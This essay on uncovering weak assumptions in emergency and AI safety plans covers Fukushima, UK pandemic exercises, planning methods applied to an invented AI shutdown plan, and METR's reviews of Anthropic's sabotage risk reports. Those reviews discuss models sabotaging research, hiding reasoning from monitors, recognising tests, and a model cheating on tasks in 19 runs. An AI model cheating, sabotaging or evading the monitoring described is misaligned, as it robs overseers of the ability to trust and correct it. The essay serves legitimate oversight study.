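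Three other investigations covered the same accident. Each was set up by people who distrusted the others, but they agreed on most of the basic problems. The government's Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations concluded in *VI. Wrap-up and Recommendations* that neither TEPCO nor NISA had made sufficient emergency preparations for a tsunami. NAIIC recommended a permanent parliamentary committee to oversee the nuclear regulator, and Japan replaced NISA with a new agency in 2012.

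### Britain's influenza plan

Before 2020 Britain had an excellent reputation for pandemic planning, and a 2019 international index ranked it second in the world overall and first for responding rapidly to an epidemic. Baroness Hallett, who chairs the official UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded in its first report, *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". She had legal powers to demand documents and took evidence from 68 witnesses.

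The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. Its authors assumed that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5 percent of those people would die if no treatment worked. For a population of 67 million, that means:

67,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.025 = 837,500 deaths

The UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy 2011 assumed that nobody could contain a new virus, either abroad or in the UK. Much of the planning was therefore about coping with deaths, including up to 315,000 in the first fifteen weeks. The strategy never mentioned suppression, which means cutting infections enough to reverse the spread. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, called this a bigger mistake than planning for the wrong virus. He had been responsible for the strategy since 2018, so he had some interest in blaming an approach he had inherited.

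In 2019, the UK government's worst case for a new infectious disease other than influenza was 200 deaths and 2,000 casualties. By June 2023, the UK had recorded more than 225,000 deaths involving Covid-19, over a thousand times as many. That was little more than a quarter of the 820,000 deaths in the government's worst case for influenza. Lockdowns and vaccines reduced the Covid toll, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the planners had clearly considered a large enough death toll. They had done so only for influenza, which they did not expect to stop, and had assumed far fewer deaths from the kind of disease that other countries had stopped.

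The figure of 200 came from the 2002 and 2003 outbreak of SARS, another coronavirus, which killed 774 people worldwide and none in Britain. The expert committee that advised on the scenario had warned that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond such an outbreak, but the health department still based the scenario solely on SARS. Successive risk assessments also stated that the department had a national contingency plan for SARS. Hallett asked for the plan, received only internal plans from two public health agencies, and was not satisfied that a national one had ever existed. Any reviewer who asked to see it in the previous decade could have found the same problem.

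Expert "challenge groups" from outside the planning team commented on the national risk assessments in 2014, 2016 and 2019, but at least some of these groups had little say over what they examined. The government's scientific committees mostly answered the questions officials put to them. Professor Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer during the pandemic, told the inquiry he would have been very surprised if a committee had raised something as drastic as a lockdown unless a senior politician had asked it to.

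### Exercises Alice and Cygnus

The government had also tested its plans. In February 2016, Exercise Alice simulated an outbreak in England of MERS, a coronavirus disease more lethal than Covid-19. MERS had caused a large outbreak in South Korean hospitals the year before. The exercise led to proposals for a briefing on South Korea's methods and for work on quarantine, but officials later paused the quarantine work in what they called a "workload prioritisation exercise". Meanwhile, South Korea built up isolation beds and a network of laboratories that could expand testing quickly, and used them against Covid-19 in January 2020.

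That October more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of an influenza pandemic. They reported that Britain's plans and capabilities were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". The simulation began in the seventh week of the outbreak, when the virus was already everywhere, so nobody could practise stopping it. Exercise Alice had involved a coronavirus, but only a small outbreak. According to Hallett, nobody in the health department or its public health agency considered the two exercises together and asked how Britain might slow or halt a new disease on a pandemic scale.

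Cygnus did show what a newcomer can contribute. During the simulation, officials asked Jeremy Hunt, the health secretary, to approve emptying every intensive care bed in the country, arguing that this would save more lives overall. He refused, partly because he did not think a politician should decide. Officials then wrote new procedures for making such decisions. Hallett attributes Hunt's fresh perspective to his lack of expertise.

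The exercise's main finding led to no action. Ministers met in February 2017 to discuss the exercise, but the record of their meeting does not mention the finding. They agreed to look at different kinds of pandemic and at more radical ways of controlling transmission, but officials left both out of the resulting work programme. The ministerial committee never met again. The board running the programme did not meet for a year from November 2018, and officials diverted effort to planning for Britain's possible exit from the European Union without a deal. Hancock told the inquiry that the board's existence had reassured him.

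Few outsiders had seen the results, so most could not complain. Only 8 of the 42 local emergency partnerships had taken part in Cygnus. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained the report only after another body went to court in 2020. It did not hear of Alice until 2022, and its chief executive said knowing about the quarantine issue would have changed local planning.

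Many witnesses blamed *groupthink*, the tendency of people in a group to think about the same things in the same way. Hallett largely agreed. She saw it in the beliefs that Britain was well prepared, that planning for influenza would cover other pandemics, and that there was no need to study measures such as mass quarantine in advance. Two witnesses, including the head of the UK Health Security Agency, rejected the explanation. Groupthink explains the choice of scenario fairly well but the aftermath of Cygnus less well. The participants in Cygnus had already disagreed with the consensus in writing, but meetings were then cancelled, staff were short, and the report reached too few people.

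### What the government changed, and Exercise Pegasus

Hallett recommended assessing a wider range of scenarios instead of relying on a single worst case. She wanted a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, with the findings published within three months. She also called for regular use of *red teams*, groups from outside government who challenge its evidence, plans and advice. She said these should include people who don't know the subject but are good at critical thinking. She recommended an independent statutory body to advise on preparedness.

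The government held Exercise Pegasus in autumn 2025 and calls it the largest pandemic exercise in the country's history. According to the ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 4th November 2025* (2025), the scenario was a new enterovirus that spread from a fictional island and came from a family that usually causes mild illness. The three main days, in September and October, covered the disease's emergence, containment and mitigation. Unlike those in Cygnus, participants therefore had to try to stop the disease, and the virus was neither influenza nor a coronavirus.

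In March 2026 the UK government replaced the 2011 document with its *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, which draws on early findings from Pegasus. The government promised around £1 billion for health protection and plans new services for mass testing and contact tracing, according to its *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published*. Hallett also wanted to abolish the arrangement that puts one department in charge of each kind of emergency, but a minister confirmed in December 2025 that it was still in use, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Disease Control* (2025).

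Publication has also been slow. A minister told the House of Lords in January 2026 that the final phase, on recovery, was due that summer and the full report in the winter, according to Parallel Parliament's *Exercise Pegasus 2025 Debate* (2026). The report would therefore appear more than a year after the three main days, though the delay is much shorter if the three-month limit runs from the end of the last phase. The government keeps a public tracker of its progress on the inquiry's recommendations, which the Cabinet Office last updated on 27 November 2026.

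### What people knew beforehand

The people running an inquiry already know which warning came true, but the planners faced many possible disasters and could not prepare fully for all of them. Katharine Hammond, who ran the British government's emergency planning secretariat until 2020, told Hallett that her staff did not realistically have the capacity to plan for multiple pandemic scenarios. A fair judgment of each plan therefore depends on what evidence against it existed at the time and who had that evidence.

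BP's plan relied on untested capacity, and anyone who compared its skimming rate with its storage in 2009 could have seen that the numbers didn't fit together. Responders had used much the same skimmers, floating barriers and chemicals after the Exxon Valdez tanker spill, 21 years before the blowout. According to a reader's comment in SkyTruth's *National Oil Spill Commission Releases Final Report* (2011), government ocean scientists had raised concerns about large spills and poor preparation only months before the blowout. A reviewer couldn't have proved how little oil the skimmers would recover without a trial at sea, but could have asked for one at the time.

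At Fukushima, TEPCO had a numerical estimate that contradicted its tsunami assumptions, and it kept that estimate from the regulator for nearly three years. Its managers could reasonably doubt the estimate, but they had much less reason to wait for certainty before protecting the generators. An outside reviewer could have argued against waiting only after learning that the estimate existed.

The British case is the hardest to judge. No document before 2020 described a coronavirus pandemic that would kill hundreds of thousands of people in the UK, and several witnesses and government departments called Covid-19 a "black swan", an event too unprecedented to foresee. Hallett rejected this, because SARS and MERS had made a coronavirus outbreak on a pandemic scale foreseeable. This is a fair criticism of leaving the scenario out, but planners who included it might still have misjudged the death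 toll or chosen the wrong measures. The evidence that the response plans were inadequate was much firmer. Three years before Covid-19, the participants in Cygnus had told the government that its plans could not cope even with the pandemic it was expecting.

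## How to find the assumptions a plan rests on

A careful reader could have spotted the storage problem in BP's spill plan by comparing two figures in it. Most assumptions are harder to find because the planners never wrote them down and may not know they are making them. Military planners, project managers and safety engineers have all developed methods for finding such assumptions. These methods are easier to compare when applied to a small invented plan.

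Suppose an AI developer has a plan for shutting down a model that starts to do damage. After an automatic alert, staff have 30 minutes to review it, 15 minutes to reach someone authorised to order a shutdown, and 15 minutes to cut off access to the model. The planners assume that serious harm would take four hours to occur. The response takes one hour, which leaves a margin of three hours.

Now suppose the authorised person takes six hours to reach at night:

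30 minutes + 6 hours + 15 minutes = 6 hours 45 minutes

At night, the plan misses its four-hour limit by 2 hours 45 minutes. The average response time would not show this. If nights last eight hours and an alert is equally likely at any time, the average is 2 hours 55 minutes, which is within the limit even though the plan fails for a third of every day.

### Assumption-Based Planning

James Dewar and his colleagues at the research institute RAND developed Assumption-Based Planning for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, when past trends had become a poor guide to the future. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) presents the method mainly as a way to strengthen an existing plan, which suits a reviewer. The method has five steps.

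The analysts begin by listing the plan's assumptions, the claims about the future that underlie it. The planners will have stated some of these. To find the rest, an analyst takes something the organisation intends to do and asks what would have to be true for that to be the right choice. This works best when there was a real choice to make. An army that stresses attack over defence must believe something about its enemies, but a promise to train excellent soldiers reveals little, since no army would choose to train bad ones. Omissions can also reveal assumptions. One sign that an Army plan relied on its long-range weapons was that the documents never discussed what to do if those weapons didn't work.

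The RAND team and the planners agreed on 23 assumptions underlying that plan, 15 explicit and 8 implicit. The team published nine as examples and judged in retrospect that only the implicit ones among the nine were arguably important.

The explicit assumptions in the shutdown plan are its four durations. But the planners chose to send every alert to an authorised person, so they must believe that this person will answer at any hour and agree to act.

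Next, the analysts pick out the assumptions that matter and could plausibly fail. In a 2002 book also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar calls an assumption *load-bearing* if its failure would force a change of plan. An assumption is *vulnerable* if some plausible event would break it within the period the plan covers. An assumption can concern something important without being load-bearing. For example, the Army expected to fight alongside other countries and had spent heavily preparing to do so, but it would have operated the same way alone.

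Dewar includes ranking the assumptions in this step. In the shutdown plan, simple arithmetic shows how wrong each assumption can be before the plan fails, if the others hold. The ranking also depends on how likely an error that large is, which is a matter of judgement.

| Rank | Assumption | Stated? | The plan fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff can reach the authorised person in 15 minutes at any hour | Only the 15 minutes | it takes more than 3 hours 15 minutes |
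| 2 | The alert comes as soon as the danger begins | No | it comes more than 3 hours late |
| 3 | The authorised person agrees to a shutdown at once | No | the decision takes more than 3 hours |
| 4 | Serious harm takes four hours | Yes | it takes less than 1 hour |
| 5 | Cutting off access stops the harm | No | the damage continues without access |
| 6 | Staff can review an alert in 30 minutes | Yes | it takes more than 3 hours 30 minutes |
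| 7 | Engineers can cut off access in 15 minutes | Yes | it takes more than 3 hours 15 minutes |

Reaching the authorised person could take thirteen times as long as planned without causing a failure, but this assumption still ranks first because people sleep, board planes and lose their phones. The late alert comes next because monitoring gaps can last a long time, as Anthropic's eleven-month gap did. A reviewer mainly worried about theft would move the fifth assumption to the top, because a stolen copy can't be recalled, however fast the response.

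Dewar and colleagues thought that people who knew the organisation well were needed to draw up the list, but that outsiders might be better at imagining what could change. For the Army, they asked 16 RAND experts, almost half of them serving officers, to pretend they had been asleep for 30 years. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before saying what the Army should now be doing. The questions showed which changes the experts thought possible, such as a United Nations strong enough to enforce its own sanctions. A reviewer could try this at an AI company by asking staff what they would want to know about the shutdown plan after a year away. Someone might well ask, for example, whether the authorised person still works at the company.

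The remaining steps deal with weak assumptions. A *signpost* is an event or threshold that clearly shows an assumption becoming more or less likely to fail. In the 1980s the oil company Shell was considering an expensive gas platform that would pay off only if prices stayed high. Prices depended partly on an informal European limit on Soviet supplies, so Shell's planners watched for signs of reform in Moscow and listed people who might lead it, among them Mikhail Gorbachev. As a simpler signpost for the shutdown plan, the company could phone the authorised person at random hours each month and count any call that went unanswered for an hour as a warning.

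A *shaping action* is usually an attempt to keep an assumption true, such as setting up a night roster with deputies. A *hedging action* prepares the organisation in case the assumption fails. For example, the company could let the night reviewer restrict the model without first getting approval, which would reduce the response time to 45 minutes. The plan would then rest on a new assumption, that a junior employee will dare to use this power at three in the morning.

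Dewar and colleagues admit that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works. They called theirs a success because Army planners found it useful, but their approval is weak evidence that the method finds more problems than an ordinary review would.

### Premortems

Sometimes people know that an assumption is weak but keep quiet about it. The psychologist Gary Klein designed the *premortem* to get them to speak, and describes it in *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007). The leader briefs the team on a plan, then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure. Starting with the project manager, they take turns reading out one reason each until all the reasons have been recorded. Bank supervisors use a similar method, the reverse stress test, which starts from a bank's failure and works back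 to its causes.

Klein describes a military software project in which one man said nothing during a long kickoff meeting, then pointed out in the premortem that a program would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. In a premortem at the company with the shutdown plan, an engineer might write that nobody wanted to wake the boss.

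Klein also says a 1989 experiment showed that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 percent better at correctly identifying reasons for it. According to *The premortem*, an online review of the evidence, the participants gave about 30 percent more reasons, but the researchers never assessed whether the reasons were good.

A 2016 experiment described in the same review is more convincing. Gallop and Bischoff randomly assigned 101 experienced managers and engineers to teams, and gave each team 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a new fuse to a torpedo. Some teams held a premortem and the others brainstormed. Judges scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found significantly more risks that were both creative and plausible. The scenario was based on a real project, and the premortem teams were also better at finding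 the surprises that its original planners had missed.

EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, from a group of contractors to the US Department of Energy, covers 39 premortems on real projects at the Savannah River nuclear site. They produced 1,232 risks, an average of 32 per premortem in about three hours. Projects later entered 425 risks in their official registers, 74 percent from premortems and 26 percent from later reviews of each project activity. The premortems' share is inflated because they came first and so were credited with the obvious risks. The risks added by the later reviews were about as likely to be serious, so a premortem is a poor substitute for working through a plan piece by piece.

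Other experiments have measured confidence instead. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found that students who did a premortem on a cybersecurity plan lost more confidence in it than students who did an unrelated task. Lower confidence helps if the plan is bad, but it doesn't show which assumption is wrong.

### Arguments with the doubts on record

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers break the main claim into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence, and they record reasons to doubt a claim, known as *defeaters*, next to it. For the shutdown plan, the main claim would be that staff will cut off the model before it does serious harm. Whoever broke that claim down would have to state the assumption that the authorised person will answer the phone at night, and would see that no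 evidence supports it.

This layout also shows how quickly small doubts add up. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined part of a case about cyberattacks that had seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95 percent confident in the whole, they needed 99.3 percent confidence in each part:

0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

With 95 percent confidence in each part, confidence in the whole plan falls to about 70 percent. That figure applies only if the parts are independent, which they may not be. In the shutdown plan, one network failure could block the alert, the phone call and the command to cut off access.

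For a trial described in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) invented a robot maker that wants an AI agent to write its product code. They listed 18 doubts, each with a target, a status and, in most cases, a severity rating. One serious doubt, still unresolved, was that an AI might act faster than its overseers could respond. The team also examined the delay between detecting a problem and suspending the agent, during which bad code could reach a product. In response, they changed the system to require code to pass its checks before joining the product, so that handling most problems would no longer depend on a quick human reaction. They recorded the remaining gap for problems found later.

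They had also taken from a Google DeepMind safety case the assumption that oversight good enough for human employees would be good enough for an AI. They withdrew it because nobody had quantified it or measured anything that could show it to be wrong.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an earlier outside review that gives an idea of the effort involved. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They first read the safety case separately, without any set method, and then used a structured method to weigh its evidence and search for counterclaims. They concluded that the test results only weakly supported the case's stronger claims. The review shows that outsiders can find real weaknesses in a developer's argument, but it had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the structured method added to careful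 reading.

### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

A shutdown plan can fail even if the alert is correct, the reviewer understands it and the switch works, because the order to shut down may come too late. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which safety engineers use in fields such as aviation and rail, can catch failures of this kind.

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied the method to AI agents working inside a developer. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the dangerous conditions that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and what information comes back. For every action in the diagram, they ask how it could be unsafe, and finally they work out why that might happen. Four prompts guide the search for unsafe actions, and they are easy to apply to an order to cut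 off the model:

- Nobody gives the order, perhaps because the reviewer dismissed the alert.
- Someone gives it when it does harm, for example by cutting off a model that a customer urgently needs.
- It comes at the wrong time, as it does at night.
- It lasts for the wrong length of time, so that access returns before anyone has fixed the fault.

Mylius examined how a shutdown might be delayed and identified causes that no test of the switch would reveal. Staff might be under pressure to finish important research, they might wrongly believe that closer monitoring was enough, or the security team might lack the authority to overrule research managers. In the shutdown plan, any of these could lead the authorised person to answer the phone promptly but refuse to approve the shutdown.

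In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to a generic AI developer reconstructed from public documents. They also found that an order to stop a model could arrive too late because the decision procedure was slow or the warning sat in a queue. The documents mentioned a power to pause or restrict models but didn't identify who held it. They identified someone who could expand a model's deployment, but nobody who could reduce it. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have settled this internally, but a reviewer should ask who can pause or restrict a model and who can reduce its deployment.

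The best evidence that STPA finds extra problems comes from a Google pilot that Mylius cites. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in a service, and Google judged that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is impressive for so little work, but Google made that judgement in hindsight, and the pilot had no comparison group of engineers who spent the same time without STPA. Mylius also found causes of failure that were missing from a published safety case for the same AI scenario, but that case was only a sketch and was not meant to cover everything.

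### Where the methods break down

These methods can easily produce more assumptions than anyone can deal with. Dewar and colleagues give no upper limit, but say that 2,000 is clearly too many. They advise cutting the list as late as possible and involving the organisation's leaders, because a planner in the 1980s might well have crossed out the disappearance of the Soviet threat in Europe as too unlikely. At Savannah River, teams ranked their risks quickly by giving each member about three votes. Barrett and colleagues (2025) suggest ranking doubts by how much they would damage the argument, how likely they are to be correct, and how much work they would take to settle.

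Outsiders often lack the information to rank what they find. Carlucci and colleagues drew about 50 items from the published safety frameworks and related rules alone, and deliberately left their hazards unranked because they had no data on how often anything went wrong. An unranked list makes it easy for a developer to fix the 40 simplest items and report that it has dealt with most of the concerns. Planners can even fill a list with weak objections whose answers make their argument look stronger. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reasoning behind each doubt, its severity, the assumptions used to judge it, and the reason for any dismissal, so that a later reviewer can check whether the dismissal was fair.

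No method can produce an assumption that nobody involved can imagine. STPA prompts analysts to think about timing, for example, but they still have to decide what goes into the diagram. Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to identify different hazards. They used a language model to suggest candidates, and warn that this can also skew what people consider. A more varied group helps, and EFCOG recommends inviting a "wild card", an experienced person with no direct connection to the project. RAND's exercise for the Army had limited variety because all the experts worked at RAND or were officers posted there. Reviewers can also borrow from earlier cases. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) sorts doubts about published safety cases into types, though the taxonomy had not yet been tested with users.

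Reviewers who follow every step can still go wrong by accepting the plan's own categories, as British officials did when they planned for influenza separately from other new diseases. In the robot maker trial, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues compared their finished argument with British government guidance on employees who turn against their employer. They found they had paid little attention to commercial secrets and had left out the possibility that an AI might influence staff. They had also assigned deliberate misuse by people to a separate safety case, so this one did not cover an AI that helps an outside attacker. They found these gaps only by using a list written for another purpose. Reviewers could use METR's assurance checklist in a similar way.

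STPA has this weakness at its first step, when analysts decide which losses count. All six losses in Mylius's demonstration fall on the AI company, and they include loss of intellectual property, reputation and research productivity. Mylius notes that a full analysis might add losses to others, such as damage to national security. If a reviewer of the shutdown plan takes "serious harm" to mean harm to the company, four hours may be a reasonable estimate, even if people outside the company would be hurt within the first thirty minutes.

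## What outside reviewers found in Anthropic's risk reports

Few outsiders have been able to examine an AI developer's argument for weak assumptions and publish what they found. METR did so three times between October 2025 and May 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's written case that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR agreed with the conclusion each time but found the reasoning less and less convincing. By May 2026, it thought the evidence in Anthropic's report was too weak to establish the conclusion.

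The October 2025 and March 2026 reviews covered *sabotage*, in which a model acts on its own initiative, against its developer's wishes, and helps cause a later catastrophe. The May review covered the risk that a model could automate research and development in AI or another dangerous field.

### Splitting the argument into claims

METR's procedure dates from its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic had described nine routes to sabotage, such as planting hidden flaws in code or corrupting the training data of later models. It had also claimed, more generally, that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks lasting more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

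METR divided this argument into 16 claims. One was that if each of the nine routes carries little risk, the total risk is low. That sounds like simple addition, but it holds only if Anthropic's list leaves out no important route. METR then judged the claims in three ways:

- *adequacy of information*: whether the developer has explained its evidence clearly, or could easily settle a doubt by sharing more
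- *analytical rigour*: whether the reasoning supports the claim, with no more confidence than the evidence allows
- *agreement*: whether METR believes the claim, on the developer's evidence or anyone else's

When METR finds a problem with the information or the reasoning, it grades the problem by its effect on the report's main conclusion.

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Minor | Very unlikely to change the conclusion |
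| Significant | Adds real uncertainty about a claim but does not affect the conclusion |
| Critical | Likely to affect the conclusion |

In Dewar's test for a load-bearing assumption, the analyst also asks whether the plan would have to change. METR graded no issue in the three reviews as critical.

Two examples from 2025 show how the grades work. Anthropic had cited people's ability to trick Opus 4 into misbehaving as a sign that it was bad at complex tasks. METR thought the two were almost unrelated, but rated the issue minor because the claim had plenty of other support. Anthropic had also judged how complicated a model's actions would have to be to sabotage safety research, without explaining its reasoning. METR called this significant, since even a fairly weak model might manage some kinds of sabotage if the company took no precautions.

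METR also complained that Anthropic's report listed several reasons for each claim without making clear which of them, if wrong, would change the conclusion. Reviewers then have to work this out for themselves, and may spend their time on the less important ones.

METR also assessed Anthropic's redactions to the public version. It considered their extent, Anthropic's reasons for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether any removed passage affected METR's own disagreements. It found the 2025 redactions reasonable but asked Anthropic to summarise how it had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between successive models, because METR's view partly depended on this. Anthropic then disclosed in its report that it had given METR an estimate of how much more *effective compute* (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) it had used.

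### The assurance checklist

A reviewer can't learn some things about a model by testing it, such as whether its developer trained it in a way that makes the tests misleading. Early in the 2025 review, METR gave Anthropic a list of ten assumptions and asked whether the company could confirm each one, with a brief explanation. In simplified form, they were:

- Nobody has trained or modified the model in a way that would quietly lower its measured ability in AI research or autonomous work.
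- The model has no surprising features that METR doesn't know about and that would substantially change what it can do.
- It does not do so much computation between one visible piece of text and the next that it could reason about complex behaviour unseen.
- The developer knows of no reason why the model's written reasoning would look misleadingly clear, honest or innocent, such as training aimed directly at that reasoning.
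- Nobody has seen the model underperform on purpose or try to distort a test at any stage of training, and the developer ran monitoring that should have caught this.
- The developer knows of no other reason why test results would be unusually misleading.
- It has not withheld anything else that researchers would consider essential for estimating the upper limit of the model's dangerous autonomous abilities.
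- METR has enough access and information to bring out performance close to the best that anyone has seen inside the company.
- The model has no known abilities that depend on tools or settings METR lacks.
- METR can read the model's full reasoning, not just a summary.

These are largely METR's own assumptions. For example, if a developer had a much better way of running the model than the one it gave METR, METR's measurements would be too low and its agreement would mean little. Because METR wrote the assumptions down, others can check its reasoning in the same way it checked Anthropic's.

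Anthropic completed the checklist, but METR could not publish the answers. METR asked Anthropic to let employees read them, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. It also got permission to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers, and METR could also contact other staff, but METR completed only one interview before publication. That employee's account did not substantially contradict the company's.

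The checklist's clearest success concerned the model's written reasoning, often called its chain of thought. People can read this text for signs of bad intentions, but it becomes less trustworthy if training has pushed the model to keep such signs out. Anthropic first answered that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR said the follow-up had helped Anthropic notice miscommunication among its staff.

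METR would have found a dishonest answer much harder to catch. When it published the review, it said that it had to assume good faith for many of Anthropic's claims, and that its current practices would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review. For example, METR could not directly verify the estimates of effective compute, and one interview would be unlikely to expose a false answer that only a few employees could recognise.

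### What changed during the 2025 review

An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones, some of them new, so more than 11 of the original issues no longer appear. Anthropic also addressed points that METR had raised in conversation.

Most of this improved the argument without making the model any safer. But METR had also recommended that Anthropic avoid unnecessary training pressure on a model's reasoning, and Anthropic proposed steps in that direction for future models.

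METR agreed with 14 of the 16 claims and mostly agreed with the other two. Its main remaining concern was that Opus 4 might act on bad motives "instinctually", without first writing anything down, in which case reading its reasoning would reveal little. A model might also learn to recognise a test without saying so. METR still thought the risk was low, partly because of experience with earlier models and partly because Opus 4's abilities were so limited.

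### A missing assumption and a survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's next sabotage report covered Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model. METR reviewed the draft it received on 11 February 2026, then wrote a second version of its review after Anthropic revised the report on 3 March. METR published both versions, so readers can see what the review changed, and recommends the earlier one because it addresses the report as Anthropic first submitted it. The March version, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, omits two significant and six minor issues that the earlier one raised. One of the significant issues was that Anthropic had mostly attributed dangerous goals to reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for succeeding at tasks. METR pointed out that such goals could plausibly arise in other stages of training too.

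METR also introduced a label for issues that Anthropic had resolved in private correspondence. The label shows the public that METR dropped a doubt, but not always why. Anthropic also told METR privately that one set of its experiments had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 had probably done worse in them than reported. This made the result less worrying, but it also made METR slightly more inclined to think that other experiments in the report contained unnoticed errors.

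For anyone studying assumptions, the March review's most useful finding was an assumption Anthropic had left out. The company had listed claims that had to stay true for its assessment to cover later models. METR wanted it to add that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model on a large scale, possibly with weaker safeguards. One of the eight routes in the new report was sabotage inside other well-funded AI developers, and Anthropic's case against it would be much weaker if a rival adopted Claude widely. According to METR, the 2025 report had included such a claim. METR still listed the omission as significant after Anthropic revised the new report.

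Another company could make this assumption false just by signing a contract, without any change in the model. No test of Opus 4.6 would show that the assessment was out of date.

METR also questioned how Anthropic had established the limits of what the model could do. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy to be informative, so its judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked them whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, given better supporting software. It reported that none of the 16 thought so, but three had at first called it likely and two had said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and afterwards counted all their answers as "no". METR noted that the follow-up might have pressured them to change their answers, and it had no detailed account of what happened.

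The way Anthropic reported the survey's result was a minor issue. METR's two main objections were that Anthropic lacked convincing evidence about the model's upper limits and that its tests for dangerous goals might not be sensitive enough. Models could probably tell that many of the test scenarios were artificial, and METR had seen misbehaviour that reduced its confidence in the tests. In its own measurements, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on a task, compared with five for the previous model, although it did not use identical setups or checks for the two.

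METR's ratings reflected these doubts. Of the 15 claims in the revised review, METR agreed with ten, mostly agreed with four, and was uncertain about one, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's assessment. That uncertainty matters because a clean result is weak evidence of safety if a dangerous model could also have produced it.

### Accepting the conclusion and rejecting the evidence

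In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* returned to the survey, which Anthropic had by then used as its main evidence that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. The least worrying answer available on the main question was "unlikely", defined as less than a 50 percent chance. An employee who thought the chance was one in a thousand had to tick the same box as one who thought it was 45 percent. Even if all 16 employees had ticked that box, Anthropic could not have concluded from the answers alone that the risk was very low.

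The survey's framing may also have influenced the answers. Employees read at the start that Anthropic would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a safety threshold, and the key question appeared under a label about abilities that "we don't expect to see". METR's randomised trials of AI's effect on programmers' productivity had also made it sceptical that people can judge such effects accurately.

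Anthropic counted one of the five employees it contacted again as a no, although that person had never directly answered the question. The original version of the May review, which METR again recommends over the updated one, treats the miscount as a significant issue. METR removed this issue from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. In fact, 15 employees put the chance below 50 percent, some only after the follow-up, and one gave no direct answer.

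METR also questioned Anthropic's use of AI research as an early proxy for dangerous work in other fields. Anthropic had assumed that models would automate AI research first. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it, because if the assumption is wrong, a model could become dangerous in biology, for example, while still looking safe by Anthropic's measure.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's original report alone. It agreed because of evidence from after Opus 4.6's release, including METR's own evaluations and months of public use without a credible report that the model had substantially automated any risky scientific field.

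A conclusion can be correct even when the reasoning behind it is flawed, and whether the flaws matter depends on the question. The later evidence was good enough for judging in May whether Opus 4.6 was dangerous. It could not show that Anthropic had adequate grounds when it released the model, because nobody had that evidence then. It also did little to inform the next decision. By the time METR finished, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered. If Anthropic had relied on a similar survey for that model, there would have been no months of public use to make up for the survey's faults.

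METR's grading scale makes this problem harder to see. The scale grades issues by their effect on the conclusion, so outside evidence for the conclusion can keep a serious flaw in the developer's argument from counting as critical. METR acknowledges that without such evidence it would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would have called some issues critical if the response had been inadequate. The ratings show "agree" for the main conclusion and no critical issues, just as they did in October 2025, when METR thought the evidence did support the conclusion. Reviewers could avoid this by separately rating whether the argument succeeded on the evidence available when the developer made its decision.

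### How much an uneventful period is worth

METR had used similar reasoning in March. It said its confidence that the sabotage risk was very low rested partly on Opus 4.6 having already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new displays of ability.

The value of such a period depends on how likely a dangerous model would have been to reveal itself. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reviewer initially sees a 5 percent chance that a model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model would cause a visible incident in one week out of five. After four uneventful weeks, the chance that the model is dangerous is:

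(0.05 × 0.8⁴) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8⁴ + 0.95) ≈ 0.021

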